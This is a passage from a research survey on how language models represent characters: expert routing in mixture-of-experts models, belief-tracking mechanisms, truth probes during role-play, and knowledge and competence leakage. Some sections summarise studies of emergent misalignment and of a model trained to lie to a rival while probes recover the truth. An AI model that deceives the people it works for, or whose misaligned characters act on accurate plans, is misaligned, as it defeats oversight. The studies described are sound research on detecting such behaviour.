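*penalty = λ × N × (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_N p_N)*

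The penalty is λ if the router uses all 128 experts equally and 16λ if it sends every token to the same eight.

This makes it difficult for most characters to have experts of their own. With balanced use, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes 8/128, or about 6%, of the tokens. A character who wrote 0.1% of the training text would supply too few tokens to make up even one expert's share. The Assistant could supply enough, but nearly all the replies in post-training are the Assistant's, so if developers keep the penalty at that stage, it will push the router to spread those replies over all the experts.

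### How much overlap to expect

Two random selections of 8 experts from 128 share an average of 8 × 8/128 = 0.5 experts, and 59% of the time they share none. Suppose the pirate and the Assistant each used eight experts on some word and shared four of them. A researcher could report that half of their experts were different, but the overlap would be eight times what chance predicts.

*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out that the overlap expected by chance depends on the model. If a model runs k of its N experts, two random selections share k/N of their experts on average. That is 6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12.5% for a model that runs 2 of 16 experts, and 3% for one that runs 8 of 256.

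Some experts are used often whatever the text, so real routing is never random. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) measured how much this matters. It labelled each step of Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning as one of six types, such as planning or reflection, and found the ten experts most associated with each type. Two random sets of ten would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.04. The overlap between datasets was 0.51 with the correct labels, and still 0.20 when the labels were shuffled so that the types meant nothing. A comparison of characters needs a similar control, because an overlap well above chance may reflect only the experts that are used often for any text.

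Wording also affects which experts a model uses. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) ran many models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models and compared the sets of experts that handled 80% of the work on each solution. When two models had solved the same problem, the sets overlapped by only about 60%, roughly the same as when one model had solved different problems. The overlap was much higher when one model had solved the same problem repeatedly.

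This could mean that the author of a text affects routing as much as its subject does. But different models also choose different words and methods, and so would a pirate character and a professor character. A 60% overlap in the experts used for the two characters' solutions therefore wouldn't show that they used different experts for the algebra.

A researcher can remove this problem by comparing routes on identical words, as *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) does to study context. But any change in the earlier text can still change the route. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that the word "bank" had an expert overlap of only 14% to 33% between a river and a financial context. A fair test would therefore put the same line of algebra after three different prompts: an instruction to be a pirate, a reworded version of that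 instruction, and an instruction to be the Assistant. A difference between the characters would count as an effect of the character only if it were larger than the difference between the two pirate prompts.

Researchers would also have to record routes while the model writes its reply. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave a model called Ling-mini pairs of prompts that differed in topic, style or language. The model used nearly the same experts for both prompts in a pair while processing them, but for some pairs its choice of experts diverged sharply once it began to answer.

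### What experts specialise in

Mixture-of-experts models differ in how much their experts specialise by subject, such as medicine or law. According to *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026), the developers of Mixtral found little specialisation by subject, while those of OLMoE found clearer specialisation by both subject and vocabulary. Some experts have narrow functions. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes one in OLMoE that helps complete rare chemical terms and another that completes the rules of role-playing games, for example by linking "DR" to "Damage Reduction". The second handles game vocabulary and has no obvious connection with playing a character.

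Most experts seem to have many unrelated jobs. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted when each expert would run, then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would be spread over about 17. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, which is closer to random than to a single subject.

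Lasy and colleagues then had a language model describe each expert by combining its features. Another model used these descriptions to predict when the expert would run, and scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 using descriptions based on the tokens the expert usually processes. People can therefore partly understand the routing, but describing it takes a list of features.

They suggest two reasons for this mixture. Subjects that rarely appear together can use the same expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing can also send related tokens to different experts, because a small batch of training text may cover only a few subjects but still has to be spread across all the experts. Both reasons apply to characters. A pirate and a tax accountant rarely appear in the same passage, so one expert could easily handle both, and removing a "pirate expert" would probably make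 the model worse at several unrelated things.

A character could still have its own combination of experts. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) followed tokens through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and found that tokens with the same sequence of experts tended to have related meanings, even in different languages. The tokens on one path included "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. With 32 experts in each layer, there are about 35 trillion ways to choose one per layer, so a pirate character could have a distinctive path even if it shared every expert with other characters. That would be closer to the assembled view than to the owned one.

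Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested what these paths do by raising the router's scores for chosen experts. They first forced a colon in computer code onto the path that colons in clock times normally take. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%, while a random path lowered it to 2%. They also applied the path of Chinese words about religion to neutral English prompts. This made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but their probability stayed below 1% at each step. A similar path for money made money words more likely too, but the model wrote no more of them than with a random path.

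The researchers think the digits took over because each digit makes another more likely. Forcing the path for only the first four tokens still produced text that was 60% digits. A pirate's voice might reinforce itself in a similar way, so briefly changing the path could perhaps start a character that then continued without the change. Athmaram and colleagues also removed single experts that the model had selected itself, which is closer to the test the owned hypothesis requires. Removing them had no reliable effect on the matching topic, possibly because other experts compensated.

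Languages are again a useful comparison. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found experts specific to particular languages mainly in the first and last layers, and experts common to all languages in the middle. Steering the router towards the experts it uses for English improved performance in other languages. The experts that specialised in mathematics and medicine did not overlap with those that specialised in languages. If characters work like languages, we would expect a model playing a pirate to use separate experts for the pirate's vocabulary, but to do algebra with the same experts it uses for other characters.

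### Traits and preferences

There is less evidence about characters themselves, but most of it suggests that a model can change how it behaves while using mostly the same experts. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that which experts a model uses depends more on the question's topic than on how the model behaves in its answer.

Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, studied sycophancy in three mixture-of-experts models. They measured how far a model's answer moved towards an opinion the user had stated. Changing only the router's choice of experts removed part of this effect and damaged the model's general knowledge. Adjusting what the attention heads and experts computed, in proportion to the strength of the sycophancy signal, removed up to 90% of the effect. At least for this trait, the computations inside the heads and experts seem to matter more than the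 choice of experts.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) came closest to testing persona routing in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*. They trained three models to follow instructions about a user's preferences, such as a formal style or explanations for beginners. They trained the routers first and then the experts those routers used most. Next, they used a crosscoder to find features specific to the trained model, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B they found 157 among 65,536. For each of these 157, they identified the expert whose use increased most when the feature was active.

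They report a "distinctiveness" of 0.94, meaning that different features seldom led to the same expert, but assigning each feature one of 128 experts at random would give about 0.99. The "stability" of 0.81 is more informative. It measures how often different samples of a feature's examples led to the same expert, and random assignment would give less than 0.01. So the features do have preferred experts, although the samples came from the same 400 examples, which would tend to raise the stability figure.

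The preferences are also far from exclusive. One feature tracked how much the audience already knew. Its preferred expert processed 52% of the tokens on which the feature was active, about eight times an average expert's share, but did not process the other 48%. Islam and colleagues raised the scores of the preferred experts in the original, untrained models. This moved the models' predictions closer to those of the trained versions than raising the scores of random experts did.

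This is good evidence that routing can carry information about preferences, but much weaker evidence that characters have their own experts. The preferences describe the user rather than the character, and characters as different as a pirate and a professor could both write for beginners. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 82% of the features were active mainly on the instruction rather than the reply. The study also didn't test whether the preferred experts made the model better or worse at a task.

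Developers can train experts to represent characters. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) describes a model that simulates people seeking help, with added experts for different patterns of behaviour. A plot of how much the model used each expert showed separate clusters, each dominated by one expert, but the plot was coloured by the most-used expert, so some separation was almost guaranteed. The model's behaviour is better evidence. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the experts slightly improved control over how much a simulated person disclosed (a score of 0.45 instead of 0.40) and resisted help (0.43 instead of 0.37).

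Training doesn't seem to produce a neat division like this by default. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proved that a one-layer model could store each kind of fact, such as which country a city is in, in its own expert. The researchers then trained small models on artificial sentences to see whether this happened. Ordinary training spread each task over many experts, and so did training with load balancing. Tasks clearly matched experts only when the researchers added a penalty for sending a token to the wrong task's expert. Accuracy was about the same with all three methods, so separating the tasks had little benefit. Ordinary training includes no such penalty for characters. However, a one-layer model is a limited guide to one with 48 layers.

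### Whether a different route means a different skill

Even if two characters use different experts, the layer's output may be similar. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, studied models made by combining the weights of several specialised ones. Merging changed the set of selected experts in 26% to 54% of cases. For tokens where this happened, the researchers compared the layer's output under the old and new routes, keeping the token's state and the experts fixed. The two outputs pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.896 to 0.976, where 1 means the same direction.

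The swapped experts weren't near-copies: even the most similar pair of old and new experts had an average similarity below 0.1. The two routes' outputs were similar partly because the routes usually had other experts in common. To control for this, Wang, Gu and colleagues built random routes with the same overlap and weighting. The random routes' outputs were less similar, by 0.11 to 0.15, so the router had apparently chosen replacement experts that made up for the change.

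Two outputs with a cosine of 0.9 can still differ meaningfully. If they have the same length and a cosine of 0.896, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other is 44% as long as the whole. The researchers therefore also tested the models on multiple-choice questions. Restoring the old routes didn't reliably improve accuracy. But scrambling the router's scores in four of OLMoE's 16 layers lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points, and restoring the normal routes reversed the loss. So changing a model's routes can reduce its skill, but doesn't necessarily do so.

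Switching off chosen experts can also change how a model reasons with little effect on its accuracy. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng did this in four models on four sets of problems, mostly by suppressing experts associated with planning. The models wrote 30% less in the median case, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Suppressing random experts usually made the models write more. The text was shorter largely because the models did less repeated checking after finding the answer. A character who checks less could therefore use different experts from a cautious one and still solve the same problems.

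### Poor routes on difficult tokens

Routing could matter more at the difficult steps of a problem. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written for hard mathematics problems. At each token, they compared the model's own route through the last layer with 32 alternatives that used the same number of experts. They scored each route by the probability it gave to the next token of the solution.

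| Type of token | Share of tokens | Model's own route | Best route tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

Fragile tokens are those where the alternative routes gave the correct continuation an average probability of 50% or less. On these tokens, the best route beat the model's own by 20.4 percentage points. The model's own route was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 3% for a route chosen at random. In three other models, the best route beat the model's own by 12 to 25 points on fragile tokens.

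These gaps exaggerate how much better the routing could be. The best of 33 routes will beat a typical one even if the differences are mostly luck, and the researchers picked the best route knowing which token came next. In a stronger test, they retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's weights. This slightly improved results on two mathematics competitions for both models tested, without changing any expert. At least some of the missing skill was therefore already in the experts.

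Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to training. The model learns only from the route it took, so the router gets no feedback on how well another route would have done on the same token. Load balancing doesn't provide this feedback, because it depends only on how often the router uses each expert.

Routing could plausibly limit a character's competence in this way. If the Assistant produced most of the mathematics in a model's training, the router may have learned good routes for the Assistant's way of writing and worse ones for a pirate's. Suppose a solution has five fragile tokens that all have to be right. A character with a 60% chance of getting each one right would succeed about 8% of the time, compared with about 1% for a character with a 40% chance. In practice a model can often recover from a wrong step, so the real difference would probably be smaller. This kind of limit would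 be a case of gating, because the pirate would have access to the same experts but not use the best ones.

Nobody appears to have measured this by persona. Yoon and colleagues didn't vary the character, and Islam and colleagues varied the user's preferences but not the difficulty of the task. Researchers could test it fairly simply by giving the pirate and the Assistant the same half-finished solution, finding the fragile tokens, and making the pirate's run use the Assistant's route at each one. As controls, they could use the route from a reworded pirate prompt and random routes with the same amount of overlap. If only the Assistant's route made the correct next token more likely, the pirate's routing would have been limiting its performance.

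## How a model holds several characters' beliefs and knowledge at once

Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. To continue the story sensibly, a language model has to track both what is in the pitcher and what Noor thinks is in it. If characters had their own machinery, we might expect part of the network to be dedicated to Noor's beliefs.

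Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found traces of both facts in Mistral-7B, a small open model. They gave the model stories like this one, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the main character would think so. Many heads carried information about the truth. Most carried none about the main character's view, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers predicted that view correctly more than 80% of the time.

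To see whether the model used this information, they steered the heads towards "the character thinks this is true, but it is false". Each story had one version in which the character sees the change and one in which the character misses it. Steering raised the share of stories that Mistral got right in both versions from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek-7B, the share barely rose (37% to 38%), because steering helped when the character missed the change but did harm when the character saw it. Steering may simply have made that model favour the outdated answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that representations of other people's beliefs are sensitive to prompt wording, while representations of the true state are fairly stable.

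### The lookback mechanism

Probes can't show how a model gets from a story to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced those steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes her container holds.

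The researchers call the mechanism they found a lookback. The model makes two copies of a tag, stores one beside information it may need later, and carries the other to a later token. Attention at the later token finds the matching copy and fetches whatever is beside it. For the question about Carla, this happens as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model tags each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character, Carla is the second, and coffee is the second drink.
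2. In layers 33 to 38, the word "coffee" holds copies of the tags for Carla and her container, along with its own tag, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and her container, so the model carries their tags to the last token. There, attention matches them to the copies at "coffee" and fetches the tag "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model matches "second drink" to the same tag in the story and fetches the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

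The best evidence for the tags comes from copying activations between stories. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with new drinks and the characters in the opposite order, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the last token already contained the word. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story and the wrong answer to both stories. This makes sense if the copied activations contained the tag "first drink", which the model then looked up in the coffee story. The result was consistent over 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model could answer correctly without the copying.

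A third lookback updates a character's beliefs. If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, Bob should know about the coffee. The model gives the sentence about visibility its own tag, and when it processes the question, it uses this tag to fetch information about the person Bob can see. That information is probably Carla's tag, but this is hard to confirm because every story has only two characters.

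To test this, Prakash and colleagues took stories in which one character couldn't see the other, so the right answer was "unknown", and copied in activations from versions in which the character could. Replacing only the activations at the visibility sentence made the model name the drink in layers 10 to 23, and replacing only those at the question did so after layer 31. In between, the model named the drink only when they replaced both. We would expect this if the model needs two matching copies of a tag.

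### One procedure for every character

In this account, the model uses the same steps to answer questions about Bob and Carla, and only the tags differ. A programmer would do something similar by writing one function, *belief(character, object)*, and passing it the character's name. A new character needs only a new tag, which would help explain how models can immediately keep track of people they have never read about. This is a clear example of shared machinery, but it covers looking up a fact rather than solving a problem, and Bob and Carla are little more than names.

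Models also seem to store what a character believes and what is true in the same place. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A small set of directions controlled the answer about Anna's belief, and the same directions controlled the answer about reality at 87% to 95% of their full strength in three models. A separate component, active when the model reached the question, determined which of the two colours it gave. Removing the component for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B's activations cut the model's accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero.

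In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han report that models handle paintings, memories and hypothetical situations in the same way. Some of the parts involved aren't specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that respond when a character's belief is out of date. Mostly the same heads respond to an outdated photograph, or to a copied Python variable that keeps its old value after the original changes. A steering direction made from the photograph questions changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one made from the belief questions did. The transfer to code was weaker, and Sahin and colleagues haven't tested whether these heads can distinguish Alice's belief from Bob's.

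Shared machinery may also make it easier for a model to confuse a character's beliefs with the facts. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a model that has learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey and is given text saying that James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model may then answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked where James thinks it is. The paper reports such errors in several developers' models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude.

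### Whether a model believes its own character

In these experiments, the model answers questions about a character without playing that character. When it plays a character, it has to speak as though the character's beliefs were true. A model playing Darwin in 1882, for example, denies knowing about DNA and should accept that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether role-playing changes what the model itself represents as true.

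The researchers used 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and five of them typical people of particular eras. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They trained probes to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, and scaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1.

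The researchers produced the characters in several ways, including prompting, fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice, and a deeper method called Open Character Training, which trains the model to follow a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then to describe itself as that character. For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice.

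Two further tests measured behaviour. In one, the model's previous reply contained a false claim, and the user responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift of false beliefs towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
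| Fine-tuning on the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned characters were convincing and stayed in character on 98% of questions about their identity. But the probe's scores for their false beliefs barely changed, and the characters usually abandoned those beliefs when challenged, often without dropping the character. They defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so they weren't giving in to every challenge. Characters produced by a prompt alone also caused little change inside the model.

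For all 15 characters, both prompting and fine-tuning made the probe score the character's false beliefs as somewhat more true than other false statements on the same topics. This effect was small compared with the difference between the probe's scores for true and false statements.

The table exaggerates how much further emergent misalignment went, because its figure of 0.28 is for the kinds of statement that shifted most, those that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Neutral statements hardly moved. But the training was on medical advice, so the change had still spread well beyond its subject. The misaligned model also defended false claims more often than true ones (56% compared with 35%). A character given the same amount of training as the misaligned model shifted less.

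Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. In support of this, the direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed almost the same after fine-tuning on a historical character (cosine similarity of about 0.97) but changed considerably after harmful training (0.58). This fits the earlier evidence that a simple switch accounts for only part of emergent misalignment in heavily fine-tuned models.

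### What a truth probe measures

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may partly be measuring how likely a statement is to appear in text, which usually goes along with truth. The historical characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, already well above the average false statement. Old scientific theories sound plausible, and many books once stated them as fact.

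A probe can also confuse the truth with what the speaker is supposed to say. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling an ally a secret number, either 0 or 1, and telling a rival the opposite. In every conversation with the ally, the true number and the number the model should say were the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either. That probe ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the secret perfectly, so the first probe's low score didn't mean the model had stopped representing the truth.

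Jayabahu cautions that the second probe had about twice as much training data and may have been reading a copy of the number from the prompt. The result also doesn't show that the model uses this information. Still, the same ambiguity affects any probe trained on an honest Assistant and then applied to a lying villain. Sturgeon and colleagues partly avoided it by training their probes on plain statements with no speaker. They also found that the direction for "what this character would believe" was almost exactly at right angles to the direction for truth.

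In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes during role-play. They gave Gemma 3 27B a prewritten conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterwards, a probe for factual answers scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, although its scores for basic science barely changed. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect, perhaps because the model wasn't playing a role in them.

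It isn't clear why these results differ from those of Sturgeon and colleagues. The historical characters were mostly tested on isolated statements, while Gemma's character had already committed to a position over several turns of conversation. Lampinen and colleagues think their probe tracked the role the model was playing rather than a deeper change in its knowledge. The quick switches during the argument support this, since the model's knowledge presumably didn't change every time the other side spoke.

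Different measures of belief can also disagree. In *Knowingly Wrong*, researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect answers to questions, including mathematics problems. The model then wrote incorrect answers, but still gave the correct ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. A truth probe became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones as the training answers became more wrong.

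When the researchers trained the model on one false fact at a time, the more strongly the probe still favoured the true version, the more misaligned the model became (a correlation of 0.96, excluding one unusual fact). This result could be compatible with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that emergent misalignment shifts what a model represents as true, though the two seem to conflict. They mainly found shifts in claims about atrocities, while this experiment measured the fact used in training. A model could learn to assert a claim it still represents as false while its representation of other claims changes.

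### Characters who know too much

A model playing a character often has information that the character shouldn't have. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a character who doesn't understand Spanish hears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character replies that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

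Zhang wrote 480 scenes like this, each with a twin that had a different hidden object and place. Zhang used the twins to account for lucky guesses. If 80% of replies mentioned the fact from their own scene and 10% mentioned the fact from its twin, the leak would be 70 percentage points. Across 11 open models, the leak was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear.

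When Zhang asked separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Even in the scenes where models answered correctly, the leak was 68 points. One character complained of not understanding a word, then mentioned an envelope and a parking lot. The hidden information also affected decisions. When it pointed to a different place, four models became 49 to 63 points more likely to send the character to search there.

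Most of the commercial models did much better. Five of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, leaked no more than 9 points in the main tests, yet almost always used the information when the character was allowed to have it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points in the language test, but only 3 when it reasoned for longer. Even models that usually leaked little could leak much more after a small change. In one set of scenes, changing only the layout of the information raised Gemma-4-31B's leak from zero to 62 points.

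Zhang also asked the open models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character. The leak fell by only 6 points, which fits the idea that a model already writes its characters from an author's position, with the whole scene in view. Telling the model to first list what the character could perceive cut the leak by 65% on average, but some models put the hidden facts in the list. Removing the hidden information from the prompt eliminated the leak.

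The open models used a skill, understanding Spanish, in the voice of a character who lacked it, which is evidence against each character having access only to its own abilities. The commercial models' silence is harder to interpret. Their characters may never have used the Spanish, or the models may have translated it and then left the translation out of the characters' replies. Zhang didn't look inside the models, so the experiment can't show which happened.

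### Shared knowledge and shared reasoning

When a character repeats something it shouldn't know, the model may have done most of the computation before the character spoke. The model interprets the Spanish sentence while processing the prompt, and attention makes the result available to everything it writes afterwards, whoever is speaking. The leak therefore shows that a character can use results the model has already computed, but not that the character could carry out a long calculation of its own while staying in role.

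Characters can also share a fact without sharing the machinery that reasons about it. Suppose the Assistant and a villain are both working out when a train arrives. The model might use the same lookbacks for both characters to find that the train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, then use different circuits for each to add the times. The experiments on beliefs would give the same results whether or not the characters shared the circuits for addition. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* describes a similar separation in how models handle a single fact. Steering could change what a model inferred without changing what it reported.

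Researchers could connect the two questions by repeating the lookback experiment with the model playing Carla and asking her to add two quantities from the story. They could first swap the tags to see whether the model finds the quantities the same way when it plays Carla as when it only describes a character. They could then disable parts of the model specific to addition and compare the damage to Carla's answers with the damage to the Assistant's.

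The fine-tuned historical characters stated false beliefs fluently but reasoned from them only about a third of the time. If a misaligned character produced by a prompt or light fine-tuning behaves similarly, its plans could rest on accurate facts even when its stated opinions are false. Emergent misalignment changed more of what the model represented as true, but it left neutral facts almost unchanged, and most plans would depend on those.

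## Whether a character's stated ability limits what the model does

The kindergartener who found a factor of a polynomial is a case from RoleCapBench, a set of 1,568 four-option exam questions. Sarapat and colleagues built it to measure competence leakage, in which a character shows more ability than it is supposed to have. The questions are split equally among four levels: New York State tests for grades 3–5, tests for grades 6–8, high-school exams, and A-levels, which British students usually take at 18. Three small models that reason before answering took the exam in six roles, from kindergarten student to university teacher.

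Prompts that assigned a role, such as "You are a kindergarten student", made almost no difference to accuracy. Averaged over the six roles, the models got 88.4%, 91.5% and 85.3% of the questions right, compared with 89.0%, 91.6% and 85.9% with no role. Two larger Gemma models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, also scored about the same in every role.

Sarapat and colleagues then tried to make the models respect their roles. The table gives accuracy on questions above the role's level, with accuracy on questions within its level in brackets:

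| Prompt | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 84.4% (91.2%) | 89.8% (93.1%) | 81.1% (88.1%) |
| Guess at random if the question is too advanced | 66.7% (89.6%) | 73.3% (88.1%) | 78.6% (87.7%) |
| Answer "idk" if the question is too advanced | 37.2% (78.8%) | 43.4% (92.0%) | 80.2% (87.8%) |
| Reasoning begins with a reminder of the role | 49.8% (87.0%) | 52.7% (87.3%) | 24.9% (51.1%) |

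Gemma and Qwen scored much lower when they were allowed to answer "idk", but the researchers counted that answer as wrong. Refusals could therefore account for the whole drop, and a refusal doesn't show that the character was unable to solve the problem. If both models were as accurate as before when they did answer, Gemma refused about 56% of the questions above its role's level (1 − 37.2/84.4), and Qwen refused about 52%.

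The instruction to guess is more revealing because it requires an answer to every question. The models had to choose an option without checking whether it was correct, which should give a score of about 25%. If each model either guessed this way or answered as accurately as usual, Gemma guessed on about 30% of the questions above its level, Qwen on 25% and OLMo on 4%. The models mostly kept solving the problems despite this instruction.

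OLMo seldom mentioned its role while reasoning, so the researchers wrote the opening of its reasoning for it, naming the role and stating that the model would not try to understand questions beyond it. OLMo's accuracy on questions above the role's level finally dropped, to 24.9%, but its accuracy on questions the character should have been able to answer also fell by over a third. Because this prompt also allowed "I don't know", the 24.9% probably isn't the result of guessing, even though it looks like it. When the researchers added a description of what each role had studied, accuracy within the role's level recovered to 68.4%, and accuracy above it rose to 37.3%.

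The weights were the same in every row of the table, so the drops are a form of gating. In one case, the gating seems to have happened before the calculation. When Qwen's reasoning began with the reminder, the kindergartener called the polynomial "too hard for me" and the model wrote no algebra, though it could have done some of the work without writing it down.

### Simulated pupils and real ones

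School levels are a rough guide to what a ten-year-old can do, so a comparison with real pupils is a stricter test. For *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken collected 71,789 answers to reading questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They matched each simulated pupil to a real one who had answered the same questions. The real pupils averaged 69%, while all six models averaged above 95% when playing fifth-graders. The best model reached 98.5%, even though the prompt included the warning that the student "may not always answer correctly".

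Prompting the models to act like a below-average student didn't reliably lower their scores, and it had little effect on one model. Limiting the model's access to the text worked much better. The model first listed up to four facts from the text, then answered when given only that list. The gap between Llama 3.3 70B's scores and the pupils' shrank from 28 points to 4.

However, the questions that were difficult for Llama still weren't the same ones that were difficult for the pupils. Question difficulty for Llama and for the pupils had a correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of pupils. Choosing facts at random also worked about as well as letting the model choose them. The model apparently scored lower because it had less information, and nothing suggests that it had become worse at reading.

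Role-play can also make a model do much worse than the people it imitates. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model, play students whose real results they knew. On the science section of Brazil's national school exam, the real students averaged 39% and the simulated ones about 82%. On Chinese third-grade mathematics, the real students averaged 83% and the simulated ones about 50%. A model of this size can almost certainly do third-grade mathematics, so it was probably making mistakes to suit the role. The role limited what the model got right, but the limit had little to do with the students' actual ability.

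The researchers got much closer to the real averages by asking the model to predict, in the third person, what a particular child would do next. In one question, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The trip takes 30 + 20 = 50 minutes, so the average speed is 600/50 = 12 metres per minute. The model predicted that one child would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, and the real child did get the question wrong. When the model played that child instead, it answered 12.

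Jiang and colleagues argue that a model needs to know the correct solution to judge where a student will go wrong. That fits the earlier point that making a realistic mistake can require most of the correct calculation, but they didn't look inside the network to check.

Without this kind of modelling, characters often show only the obvious signs of weakness. *SWIM* (2026) reports that when a Claude model had to write like a weak student, it made more spelling and capitalisation errors and used much simpler sentences than real weak writers. A model fine-tuned for the task had more realistic sentence structure but made 84% fewer grammatical errors than the real students.

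### Why characters know too much

We would expect competence leakage if characters share machinery. It is harder to explain if each character can use only its own machinery, because kindergarteners don't write about algebra, so an algebra circuit for a kindergartener character would not have helped the model in training.

However, the model might have stepped out of character to do the algebra, as Qwen's reasoning suggested in the opening example. Developers reward models for correct and helpful answers, so a model may interpret "You are a kindergarten student" as a request about tone. *StudentSim* (2026) calls this the "competence paradox", in which a model's habits of reasoning and helping override the description of the student. If so, leakage reveals more about how the model interprets the user's request than about its machinery.

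Base models offer a partial test, because they haven't had this training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions as simulated users in conversations. In a travel-planning task, the post-trained models mentioned between 2.8 and 6.6 of the user's preferences per message. Real users mentioned 0.9, and base models 0.9 to 1.2. In one example, the assistant asked how the user was. A person and a base model both replied that they were fine, but a post-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Post-training seems to make characters volunteer information that a real person would hold back.

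Kang and colleagues add, without giving measurements, that base models reproduce many of the false facts and faulty methods typical of real people, though usually less often than people do. They also say that base models, like post-trained ones, struggle to "unknow" what a character shouldn't know. If they are right, post-training makes leakage worse but isn't its only cause, so shared machinery could be part of the explanation.

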